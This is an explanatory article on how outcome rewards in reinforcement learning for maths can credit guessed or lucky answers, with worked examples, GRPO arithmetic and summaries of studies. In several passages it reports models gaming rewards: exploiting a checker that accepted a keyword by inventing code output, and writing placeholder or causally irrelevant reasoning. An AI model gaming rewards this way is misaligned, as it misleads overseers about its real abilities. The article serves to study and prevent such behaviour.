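# Guessable answers in mathematical training questions: right answers without a derivation, and how to prevent and detect them

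## What an outcome reward checks and what it cannot see

Developers teach language models mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics the score is usually an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference answer stored with the question. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and most open reasoning models now rely on it. A known weakness is that an attempt can reach the right answer without establishing it, since the model may have guessed or made a mistake that happened not to affect the answer. Such an attempt earns the same reward as a proof. How often this happens depends a good deal on the question, because some answers are much easier to reach by accident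 than others.

### From question to reward

A round of training begins with a batch of questions, each with its reference answer. The model writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each question. Each rollout consists of written reasoning followed by a final answer, which the prompt tells the model to put in a fixed place, usually a box, where a program can find it. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual rule: a program extracts the contents of the box, compares them with the reference answer, and assigns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The checker, the program that decides whether the two match, may be a few lines of string comparison, a computer-algebra routine that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, or a second language model. The training algorithm then compares the rollouts for the same question and shifts the model's parameters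 towards those that scored higher.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report that made the method popular, describes a training run with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to placing the reasoning between the right tags, but did not depend on the content of the reasoning. Over the run, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

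A little notation makes the gap plain. Let a rollout be a pair (z, a), where z is the written reasoning and a the final answer, and let b be the reference answer. The outcome reward is

r(z, a) = 1 if the checker finds that a matches b, and 0 otherwise.

The reasoning z appears only on the left side of the equation, so two rollouts with the same final answer receive the same reward, even if z is nonsense or empty.

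### Why developers score only the answer

For many tasks, it is hard to write out a correct solution but easy to check a final answer against an answer key. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, builds its whole account on this observation. The model makes its own attempts, and training pushes it towards the ones that end in a correct answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that the reward is attractive because it takes little compute, needs no human annotation, and has a reputation for being difficult to game. That reputation has some basis, because confident prose around an answer doesn't affect a comparison with a stored number, whereas a language model acting as judge can approve a response that contains only a colon.

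DeepSeek-AI had two further reasons for not scoring the reasoning in *DeepSeek-R1*. It had found that learned reward models, which are neural networks that estimate how good a response is, were open to reward hacking in large training runs, meaning that the model being trained finds ways to raise its score without doing the task better. It also suspected that reasoning patterns set by humans would limit the model. Any proposal to score the reasoning has to address these reasons.

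The alternative is a process reward, which depends on the quality of the reasoning steps as well as, or instead of, the final answer. Human annotators can judge the steps at considerable expense, so developers often train a process reward model to score them instead. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) compares the two kinds of reward and describes outcome rewards as trustworthy but sparse. A single number gives every word in a rollout the same credit, and when all the rollouts for a question fail, the model has nothing to learn from. Step scores still provide a signal in that case, but they come from a model with its own biases. When Agrawal and colleagues compared step scores with actual correctness, the two agreed reasonably well on a standard set of problems but much less well on harder sets, where many solutions with correct answers received low scores. Training directly on the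 combined step scores raised those scores while accuracy stayed flat.

Developers can therefore use a nearly exact check of the final answer or an error-prone check of the whole solution. Most have chosen to check only the answer, which is reasonable when a correct answer is good evidence of a correct solution. The strength of that evidence varies from question to question.

### One question, several ways to score 1

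Take a question from the 2019 American Mathematics Competitions. A positive integer n satisfies

(n+1)! + (n+2)! = 440·n!

and the solver must give the sum of the digits of n. (The factorial k! is the product of the integers from 1 to k.) In the contest, students chose among five options: 2, 5, 10, 12 and 15. The question has since found its way into public training data without the options, with an instruction to box the final answer and with 10 as the reference answer.

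The derivation is short. Since (n+1)! = (n+1)·n! and (n+2)! = (n+2)(n+1)·n!, dividing both sides by n! leaves

(n+1) + (n+2)(n+1) = 440.

Factoring n+1 out of both terms on the left gives (n+1)(n+3) = 440. Since 440 = 20·22, n = 19 is a solution. It is the only positive integer solution because the product increases with n. The digits of 19 add up to 10.

A rollout that contains only the boxed number 10, with no work, scores 1. So does a rollout in which an algebra error leads to n = 28, because 2 + 8 = 10 and the checker receives only the 10. Substitution would expose the error, since 29·31 is 899. A rollout that ends with n = 37 also scores 1, although 38·40 is 1,520. Nine of the integers from 1 to 99 have digit sum 10 (19, 28, 37, 46, 55, 64, 73, 82 and 91), so picking n at random from that range would give the right n one time in 99 but earn the reward one time in 11.

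The problem comes from the last step of the question, which asks for the sum of the digits of n. All the mathematical work goes into finding n, but nine different values of n have the same digit sum. If the question had asked for n, the rollouts with 28 and 37 would have scored 0.

Asking for n would still miss some errors. Suppose a rollout loses the term (n+1)! somewhere and arrives at (n+1)(n+2) = 440. This equation has no integer solution, and its positive root is about 19.5. The rollout rounds down to n = 19 and answers 10. Its value of n is correct even though the equation that produced it is wrong. Besides guesses and lucky slips, there are other ways to reach an answer without deriving it, such as testing the offered options or extending a pattern from a few cases.

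### Checker errors, false positives and unexpected methods

People who complain that a reward is "wrong" may mean quite different things, and the remedies differ as well.

Sometimes the checker compares answers incorrectly. For example, a rollout can derive 10 correctly but score 0 because it put a full stop after the number. To measure how common such errors are, Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one of them, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures on the kinds of input it was supposed to handle. Checkers can also accept wrong answers. One allowed a relative difference of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the reference answer was 10,000. In Xin's tests, it accepted every answer that was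 off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller.

Rule-based checkers generally err towards strictness. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of rule-based and model-based checkers, describes the rule-based ones as precise but prone to rejecting correct answers. For mathematics, the review by Gupta and Joshi gives a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. At least 99 of every 100 answers that such a checker accepts are therefore correct, but it rejects an average of 7 to 14 of every 100 correct answers. Better software can reduce these errors, but even a flawless checker would accept the rollout that found n = 28, because its final answer and the reference answer are both 10.

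That rollout is a false positive, meaning a solution with a correct final answer but no valid derivation. A derivation is a chain of reasoning that establishes the answer from what the question states. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the term this way in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, and they name outcome rewards as a main cause because such rewards credit any path that ends at the right answer. Gupta and Joshi generally keep "false positive" for a checker that accepts a wrong answer, but they add that the label depends on what the designer meant to reward. Rewarding the rollout with n = 28 was correct if the aim was a correct final answer, but mistaken if the aim was valid reasoning, even though every component of the system worked as its programmers intended. Guessable answers are a problem only under the second aim, which is the aim of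 any developer who hopes to train reasoning or who reads a high score as a sign of it.

An unexpected method is harmless if it derives the correct answer. The digit-sum question has several good solutions. Random Math's *problem 6*, a solution page for the contest, completes the square: adding 1 to both sides of n² + 4n + 3 = 440 gives (n+2)² = 441 = 21², so n = 19. LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2019 AMC 12B 第 4 题*, from a contest-preparation site, factors the same equation as (n−19)(n+23) = 0 and keeps the positive root. Even trial is a derivation if the solver computes 19·21 = 399 for n = 18 and 20·22 = 440 for n = 19, then notes that the product keeps growing for larger n.

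It can be hard to decide whether an attempt counts as a derivation. If the solver tries 19, sees that it works and stops without considering other values of n, the attempt shows that 19 is a solution but not that it is the only one. A strict examiner would call that incomplete, while a lenient one would accept it because the question implies that there is a single answer. An outcome reward avoids this dispute because it checks only the final answer, and it gives full credit to a good method that nobody had thought of. The design of a process reward has to settle whether such an attempt is complete, and a process reward that compared each rollout with a single model solution could mark down a solver for completing the square instead of factorising.

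### Where the concern came from

The worry predates the current generation of reasoning models. Researchers usually go back to the comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). The models were weak by present standards, and the test was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. But the design cleanly separated errors in the final answer from errors in the reasoning, which most evaluations still combine.

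The DeepMind team started from one 70-billion-parameter language model and trained it in different ways. In the outcome-based version, the model wrote its own solutions, and training kept those with the correct final answer. In the process-based version, the model learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. At test time, each version produced 96 solutions per problem, and the most common answer was used as its final answer. The two versions were wrong about equally often, 23.5% of the time for the outcome-based model and 22.3% for the process-based one.

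Human annotators then looked for wrong steps in solutions whose final answers were correct, using 200 problems for each model. They found one in 19.8% of the outcome-based model's solutions and in 11.4% of the other model's. The rates are 7.9% and 4.8% if both annotators had to object, and 31.7% and 18.0% if only one did, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap persisted when the researchers used a learned reward model to choose among the solutions, with error rates of 12.4% and 4.4%.

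One of the faulty solutions is to a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then stated that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and gave the correct answer, 12.

Uesato and colleagues thought mathematics was a favourable case for outcome rewards, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong final answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards correct steps. One of their results supported this view. They trained a reward model only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, yet its predictions agreed with human judgements of individual steps 85% of the time and with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. When they trained the outcome-based model against this reward model instead of directly against the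 final answer, the share of correct answers with a wrong step in the solution fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

Their argument is sound for questions where a wrong step leads to a wrong answer. On those questions, an outcome reward catches many of the errors that a process reward would, with a fraction of the effort. The digit-sum question does not meet this condition, since eight wrong two-digit values of n lead to the right answer.

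The concern persisted as models grew stronger. In November 2025, the laboratory behind *DeepSeek-R1* reassessed its own approach in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) credited final-answer rewards with taking models from poor results to near-perfect scores on contests such as the AIME within a year. But they called the reward an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning, because a model can reach the right answer through "flawed logic or fortunate errors", and reported that models trained this way still frequently wrote invalid proofs. They rewarded their new model for the proof itself.

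## How lucky answers change what training rewards

An outcome reward encourages sound reasoning only if sound reasoning earns the reward more often than other approaches do. On a given question, that depends on how often the model reasons soundly and how often it reaches the right answer when it doesn't.

### What a guess is worth

Call a rollout sound if it contains a valid derivation, and let s be the share of sound rollouts on a question. Let α be the probability that a sound rollout ends in the correct answer. It is usually close to 1, but a model can miscopy its own result. The guess rate g is the probability that an attempt without a valid derivation still ends in the correct answer. The probability of earning the reward is then

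P(reward) = s·α + (1 − s)·g.

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, split the reward in this way and call the second term "spurious rewards". These are the rewards that go to false positives. Their share of all rewards is

(1 − s)·g / [s·α + (1 − s)·g].

Despite its name, the guess rate covers every kind of unsound attempt, including a long calculation whose errors happen to cancel.

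Suppose a model derives the answer in 5% of its rollouts, and these always succeed. If the other rollouts pick at random among four options, g is 0.25. Then 5% of all rollouts earn the reward through a derivation and 23.75% earn it by luck, so 83% of the rewarded rollouts are false positives. For the digit-sum question from the 2019 contest, g is about 1 in 11 if unsound rollouts land on a random n below 100, and false positives make up 63% of the rewarded rollouts. Asking for n itself would lower g to about 0.01 and the share of false positives to 16%. If unsound rollouts pick at random among a thousand integers, g is 0.001 and the share is 2%.

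The problem shrinks as the model improves. Once the model derives the answer in half of its rollouts, only 20% of the rewards at g = 0.25 go to false positives. Luck matters most on questions the model can rarely solve, which are often the ones developers hope it will learn from.

### Scoring within a group

To compare the rollouts for a question, many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant of it, which treats them as a group. If m is the mean of the group's rewards and d their standard deviation, a rollout with reward r gets the score

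A = (r − m) / d,

which researchers call its advantage. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a small example in which four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 1 and 0 get advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. The update makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

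In the four-option example, 28.75% of rollouts earn the reward, so for a large group m is 0.2875 and d is √(0.2875 × 0.7125), or about 0.453. A correct rollout scores (1 − 0.2875)/0.453 = +1.57 and a wrong one −0.64. Sound rollouts are always correct here, so they all score +1.57. Unsound rollouts score +1.57 a quarter of the time and −0.64 otherwise, so they average −0.08. Training still favours soundness, but each lucky guess also scores +1.57, and there are nearly five lucky guesses for every sound rollout.

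The same calculation for other guess rates, with sound reasoning still in 5% of rollouts, gives these figures:

| Guess rate | Rollouts that earn the reward | False positives among them | Score of a correct rollout | Average score of an unsound rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 28.8% | 83% | +1.57 | −0.08 |
| 1/11 | 13.6% | 63% | +2.52 | −0.13 |
| 0.01 | 6.0% | 16% | +3.98 | −0.21 |
| 0.001 | 5.1% | 2% | +4.32 | −0.23 |

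Lucky guesses do little lasting harm if nothing distinguishes them from unlucky ones, because the upward and downward updates roughly cancel. But some ways of guessing work better than others. At g = 0.25, a guessing habit that is right 40% of the time has an average advantage of (0.40 − 0.2875)/0.453 = +0.25, so training strengthens it even while discouraging unsound rollouts overall.

### A theorem in favour of outcome rewards

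Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that GRPO favours sound reasoning under two assumptions. The first is that sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than unsound reasoning (α > g). The second is that the group is large enough for the mean and standard deviation of its rewards to be stable, and that those rewards are not all equal.

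The proof takes a few lines. The mean reward m approaches s·α + (1 − s)·g. Subtracting it from the average reward of a sound rollout, α, leaves (1 − s)(α − g). Subtracting it from the average reward of an unsound rollout, g, leaves −s(α − g). The average advantages are therefore

(1 − s)(α − g)/d for sound rollouts, and

−s(α − g)/d for unsound ones.

If α exceeds g, the first is positive and the second negative, however rare sound reasoning is at the start. Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of sound reasoning keeps rising. They also expect α to rise and g to fall during training, which would speed up the process, though the proof does not establish this. They concede that the first assumption can fail. A bias left over from earlier training may produce right answers, and GRPO would then reinforce it.

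The theorem explains why outcome rewards work as well as they do. A guess rate of 0.25, or even 0.5, does not reverse the sign as long as derivations nearly always succeed. But the theorem applies to averages over large groups, and the groups used in practice are small.

Suppose that only 0.5% of rollouts contain sound reasoning. A group of 16, the size used for *DeepSeek-R1*, then has a 92% chance of containing no sound rollout. With g = 0.25, a group without one typically has four lucky guesses, which score +1.73 each, and twelve misses, which score −0.58 each, so the update can reinforce only guesses.

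Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derived the probability that a group of N rollouts produces an update but contains no example of some rare kind of correct rollout. If sound rollouts always succeed, and μ is the overall probability of reward, it is

(1 − s)^N − (μ − s)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

For the group of 16 at g = 0.25, this is 91%. At g = 0.001 it is 1.5%, because most groups contain no correct answer and leave the model unchanged. A question that is too hard for the model therefore mostly wastes computing time if its answer is difficult to guess, but trains the model on lucky guesses if the answer is guessable.

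Plyusov and colleagues also showed, in a simplified model of the update, that correct rollouts missing from a group can lose probability while the total probability of a correct answer rises. Larger groups help only slowly. If each rollout has a 0.5% chance of being sound, a group needs 139 rollouts before it is more likely than not to contain a sound one. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems and found that the reward raised the solve rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a success on it.

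### Trying to derive against guessing

A model can try to derive the answer more often, but some of those attempts will fail, so it can't simply produce more sound derivations. The theorem's division of rollouts into sound and unsound hides this further difficulty.

Now consider a case where s is still 5% and g is still 0.25, but half of the rollouts attempt a derivation. One attempt in ten succeeds and the rest end in wrong answers. The other half guess immediately and are right 47.5% of the time. The overall figures are the same as before, so a sound rollout still scores +1.57. But attempting a derivation scores (0.10 − 0.2875)/0.453 = −0.41 on average, while guessing scores +0.41. Successful and failed derivations tend to begin in the same way, so an update that makes the failures less likely also makes the opening steps of the successes less likely. Whether the model keeps attempting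 derivations depends on how quickly it gets better at them.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a similar contest in small models. A model received a reward of b for a verdict that no checker could confirm, such as "this program is correct". It received r for the opposite verdict if it supplied evidence that a checker accepted, such as an input on which the program fails. If the model's evidence passes the check at rate p before training, an honest attempt earns an average reward of p·r. The simplest prediction is that honest attempts survive when p·r exceeds b.

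The experiments covered logic puzzles, buggy programs, and school mathematics with a reward for answering "I don't know". No run with p·r above b collapsed, where collapse means that the model almost stopped giving the honest verdict. Below that threshold, the model kept making attempts only if they improved before the unchecked verdict replaced them. On one logic task with p·r/b at 0.95, all four runs first became less honest and then recovered, giving the honest verdict in 68–85% of the relevant cases. Four control runs rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start but no added reward for improvement, and all four collapsed.

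Applying this to guessing is only an analogy, because the unchecked verdict was rewarded every time and a guess is rewarded only sometimes. The analogy still suggests that a question setter should compare the guess rate with the success rate of the model's attempted derivations. That comparison favours derivation much less than comparing α with g does.

### Random luck and learnable luck

Lucky answers can also be treated as noise in the reward. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a checker that accepts good solutions at one rate and bad solutions at another. Its equations predict that bad solutions eventually die out if the rate for good solutions is higher, with noise mainly affecting how long this takes, and that bad solutions take over if their rate is higher. Training runs on Python tasks with artificial checker errors showed the predicted change of direction at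 the point where the two rates are equal. In the notation used here, the difference between the rates is α − g, so this is close to the result of Wen and colleagues.

Small amounts of random error in the reward seem fairly harmless. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports GRPO runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with false positives deliberately added to the reward. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 48.4% with no added false positives, 47.6% with 5% and 46.8% with 10%.

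But a model can learn to guess well, whereas it can't learn to cause random errors in the checker. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random checker errors with errors that depended on what the model wrote. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums of decimal numbers. Moderate rates of random error delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the checker instead accepted any answer close enough to the true one, the models learned to be approximately right. By about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and accuracy stalled below the level reached in training without checker errors.

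In other runs, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and did mostly correct arithmetic, but their accuracy levelled off early. When it was "python", they wrote code that they could not run and invented its output, and their accuracy fell to near zero. Accuracy could collapse completely even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. The initial guess rate is therefore an incomplete measure of the risk, because training can raise it.

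Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found much less harm from errors that occur naturally. Zhang trained small code models on the same 250 programming tasks with either the original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through, or a larger set of about 105 per task. After 400 steps, the main model's accuracy on new tasks was only 0.20 percentage points lower with the original tests, with a likely upper limit of 0.75 points. Nearly half of the false positives in that model's training were actually wrong programs, but their rate did not grow, and the untrained models already produced the same errors.

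A plausible reason for the difference is that a wrong program that passes three weak tests gets no reward on the next task, whereas an approximate answer or a magic word works across tasks. By the same logic, a few mathematics questions that can be guessed in unrelated ways would be a modest problem, but a large set in which the same guessing habit often gives the right answer would be a serious one. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the main runs were short, so the result does not rule out growth in larger models or longer training.

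### Does the reasoning improve?

Wen and colleagues tested their theorem on the base model Qwen2.5-32B and on a version of it trained with outcome rewards under DAPO, an open recipe. They were responding to a puzzle about pass@k, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. Trained models beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base models often catch up when k is large. Some researchers had concluded from this that the training adds no new reasoning.

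Lucky answers are another possible explanation. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also correct. They had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each solution several times and compared the results under lenient, majority and strict rules for combining its verdicts. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

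On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model caught up with the trained model under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead under the stricter measure at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear for AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the base model's training data ended. On easier sets the difference was small, and training did not improve results on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

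To see when the change occurred, they repeated the DAPO training on about 17,000 questions with integer answers. The share of correct answers backed by correct reasoning rose from the start, and the stricter measure improved on AIME 2024 within 20 steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. This may be because GRPO gives every rollout in a group an advantage of zero when they all have the correct answer, so the flawed reasoning is not penalized.

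This is good evidence that outcome rewards can improve mathematical reasoning, but it comes from one family of models and relies on a fallible judge. The integer answers in the training set may also have kept the guess rate low.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, reached a less encouraging result with different measures. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability given the full reasoning. CIR is the average difference, where zero means the reasoning made no difference. Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could follow the reasoning to an answer. They gave a second model the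 reasoning with the answer removed, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which the second model gave the same answer both times.

They trained small models on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. For the main 3-billion-parameter model, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answer was effectively fixed before it wrote any reasoning. In the extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number-placement puzzle wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

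Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer without written reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, it did about as well as it had with reasoning, with accuracy 5 percentage points higher on average. On the other tasks, accuracy was 18 points higher with reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

In these results, the model had probably learned to work out the answer internally without writing the steps, rather than to guess. Several of the tasks ask for a complete transformed grid, which is very hard to get right by luck. Someone who reads solutions as evidence of reasoning still sees a correct answer without a derivation, as they would with a lucky guess. In the theorem, an unwritten method raises the success rate of rollouts without valid written reasoning. If that rate is almost equal to α,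 writing a derivation gives almost no advantage.

The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Wen and colleagues asked whether the written reasoning was valid, while Yu and colleagues asked whether the model used it and whether a reader could recover the answer from it. A model can write a valid derivation for an answer it already had, or use a faulty derivation to reach its answer. The findings agree where the subject matter overlaps. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Their results on puzzles do refute the broader claim that rewarding correct answers always improves reasoning, but they also found that modest changes to the training could prevent the decline.

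### Changing only the guess rate

None of these studies isolates the property that a question writer controls. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) comes closest, because it used the same problems with rewards that were easier or harder to earn by luck. In one task, the model received a list of 5 to 16 numbers and had to find the longest increasing subsequence, meaning the longest selection that rises when read in order. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, it is 335, 452, 606. The model had to report both the positions of the chosen numbers and how many there were. One version of the reward checked only the length, a small integer, and another required the exact positions.

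When rewarded only for the correct length, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates. For each test problem, the researchers took the model's most common response out of 256 samples. This response had the right length for 58% of problems but the right positions for only about 8%. Rewarding the exact positions raised these figures to 63% and 42%.

A second task asked for the largest set of activities that did not overlap in time. Rewarding the easily guessed answer did improve the full solution on this task. The most common schedule was exactly right for 0.4% of problems before training and 34% afterwards, though rewarding the schedule itself raised this to 72%. Rewarding a low-information answer can therefore teach part of a method on one problem and almost none of it on another.

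Even this comparison changes more than the guess rate, because the stricter reward also checks much more of the solution. The largest gains are in the output it directly rewards. Guo and colleagues kept the questions fixed and varied the number of options from 2 to 10, but extra options also change what the model reads and which wrong answers it can eliminate.

There seems to be no published experiment that varies only the guess rate and then checks whether the solutions are sound. One could train two copies of a model on the same problems, asking one for n and the other for the sum of n's digits, and compare how often each derives n correctly on new problems. Until someone does this, estimates of the effect's size in mathematical training have to rely on the arithmetic and on related experiments.

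## Ways to reach the right answer without deriving it

The guess rate combines attempts that can look very different. Question writers need to tell them apart because a change that blocks one shortcut can leave another open. For example, removing the options from a multiple-choice question stops a solver from testing them, but the solver can still guess the answer from a pattern that is visible after three cases. The written solution usually contains a clue, most often a missing argument where the question gets hard.

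### Starting from a plausible answer

Many contest questions have small whole numbers as answers, and a question that begins "how many" often has the answer 0, 1 or 2. Mang and colleagues tested leading models on one that asks how many ordered pairs of positive real numbers (a, b) satisfy

(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab.

The answer is 1, which a solver could guess without using the equation. The derivation uses the inequality x + y ≥ 2√(xy) for positive x and y, with equality only if x = y. The three brackets are therefore at least 2√(2a), 4√b and 2√(2ab), whose product is 32ab. The equation holds only if all three inequalities are equalities, so a = 1/2 and b = 1.

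A bare guess is easy to recognise here, because the number 1 appears without the pair. Guesses are sometimes explicit, as when a model quoted in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing a candidate. On the question about pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 found the correct pair by trial and tried some alternatives without success. It then concluded that the first pair was the only one, although a few failed attempts can't rule out the infinitely many pairs it did not try.

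A solver can also propose a candidate and check it carefully, but against only some of the conditions. In an example from *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the solver must find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|, given that |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for every x from 0 to 1. A Qwen model assumed that the quadratic equals 1 at both ends of the interval and −1 in the middle. This gave 8x² − 8x + 1, which stays within the bounds, so the model answered 8 + 8 + 1 = 17.

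The answer is correct, but the check shows only that 17 is possible. It does not show that nothing larger is. If f stands for the quadratic, the missing argument is that

a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) − 4f(1/2), b = −3f(0) − f(1) + 4f(1/2), c = f(0).

Each value of f lies between −1 and 1, so |a| and |b| are at most 8 and |c| is at most 1. When a question asks for the largest, smallest or only possible value, a solution that shows only that the value can occur is probably missing the proof that no larger, smaller or other value is possible.

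Published solutions can have the same fault. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad questions. The problem is to find all functions that satisfy a certain equation. The reference solution checks that the two functions in the answer key work, then concludes that they are the solutions without showing that there are no others.

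### Working from the options

Multiple-choice options give the solver a short list of candidates. Suppose the roots of x² − 13x + c = 0 differ by 3, and the solver must choose c from 30, 36, 40 and 42. In the intended solution, the roots add up to 13 and differ by 3, so they are 8 and 5, and c is their product, 40.

Back-solving means testing the options against the conditions instead. For each option, the solver looks for two factors that add up to 13 and checks how far apart they are:

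| Option | Factors with sum 13 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 and 10 | 7 |
| 36 | 4 and 9 | 5 |
| 40 | 5 and 8 | 3 |
| 42 | 6 and 7 | 1 |

Only 40 fits. The solver never had to combine the sum and the difference to find the roots, which the question was meant to test. In a written solution that uses back-solving, the solver mentions the options early, then substitutes them one after another until one works. Even without the options, a solver could find the answer by search, since only six pairs of positive whole numbers add up to 13.

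Eliminating wrong options takes less work but may not identify the answer. If 45 had been among the options, a solver could have discarded it because real roots require c to be at most 169/4, or 42.25. Discarding one wrong option out of four raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/4 to 1/3, and discarding two raises it to 1/2. *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt for a multiple-choice specialist that recommends eliminating options by sign, units, magnitude or parity and substituting the rest into the problem.

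Some solvers choose an option by its appearance alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the options without the question and examined how a few of them reasoned. One model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. Such a reason is easy to spot when the model writes it down, because it has nothing to do with the subject of the question.

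### Searching until something fits

A solver sometimes finds the right answer by searching and stopping at the first success. For example, suppose the question is "Find the prime p for which p² + 2 is also prime." Trying p = 2 gives 6, which is not prime, and p = 3 gives 11, which is. A solver who stops there has the right answer after two attempts but has not ruled out larger primes. The missing argument is that a prime above 3 is not divisible by 3, so its square leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, which makes p² + 2 divisible by 3 and therefore not prime.

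A numerical search starts by using approximate values to find roughly where the answer lies. Ren and colleagues' main mathematical example is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root of that number, about 200,162.3, and reasoned that the primes must lie nearby. It tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality, then multiplied candidate sequences until one gave the required product. Other numerical searches repeatedly halve an interval or refine an estimate until it stops changing. A solution found this way lists trial values where a reader would expect an equation solved for the unknown.

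A numerical search often produces a decimal when the question requires an exact value, so the solver has to guess which expression the decimal represents. For example, the largest root of x⁴ − 10x² + 1 = 0 is about 3.146. A solver who tries sums of familiar square roots will soon find that √2 + √3 is about 3.1463 and may write it down as the answer.

√2 + √3 is the correct answer, but matching it to three decimal places doesn't establish that. The numbers √9.9 and 151/48 also round to 3.146, and the solver chose √2 + √3 mainly because it looks like something a question writer would choose. Matching more decimal places would make a coincidence less likely. The solver can derive the answer by treating the equation as a quadratic in x², whose larger solution is x² = 5 + 2√6, which equals (√2 + √3)². If a solution goes from an approximate value to an exact expression without such a step, the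 solver has matched a decimal rather than derived the answer.

### Trusting a special case

Questions about the 2025th term of a sequence invite the solver to compute a few terms and extend the pattern. One question from the 2025 AIME starts with x₁ = 25/11 and defines each later term by

x(k+1) = (x(k) + 1/x(k) − 1)/3.

In one problem, the 2025th term of a sequence is m/n in lowest terms, and the solver must find the remainder when m + n is divided by 1,000. Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini computed m + n for the first three terms and got 36, 432 and 62,208. These equal 36·12⁰, 36·12¹ and 36·12³, so the model extrapolated the formula 36·12^(2^(k−1) − 1) for the kth term, which gave the correct remainder, 248. Its output mentioned that the formula could be proved by induction but did not include a proof.

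The proof is short. If one term is m/n, the next is (m² − mn + n²)/(3mn), whose numerator and denominator sum to (m + n)². Since m + n is divisible by 3 and m and n have no common factor, exactly one factor of 3 cancels. Each sum is therefore one third of the square of the previous one, which gives the formula and keeps the sum divisible by 3.

An unproved pattern can fail at the next case. Joining 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points on a circle by straight lines divides the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31, not 32. Phrases such as "this suggests" or "the pattern continues" often appear where a proof should be.

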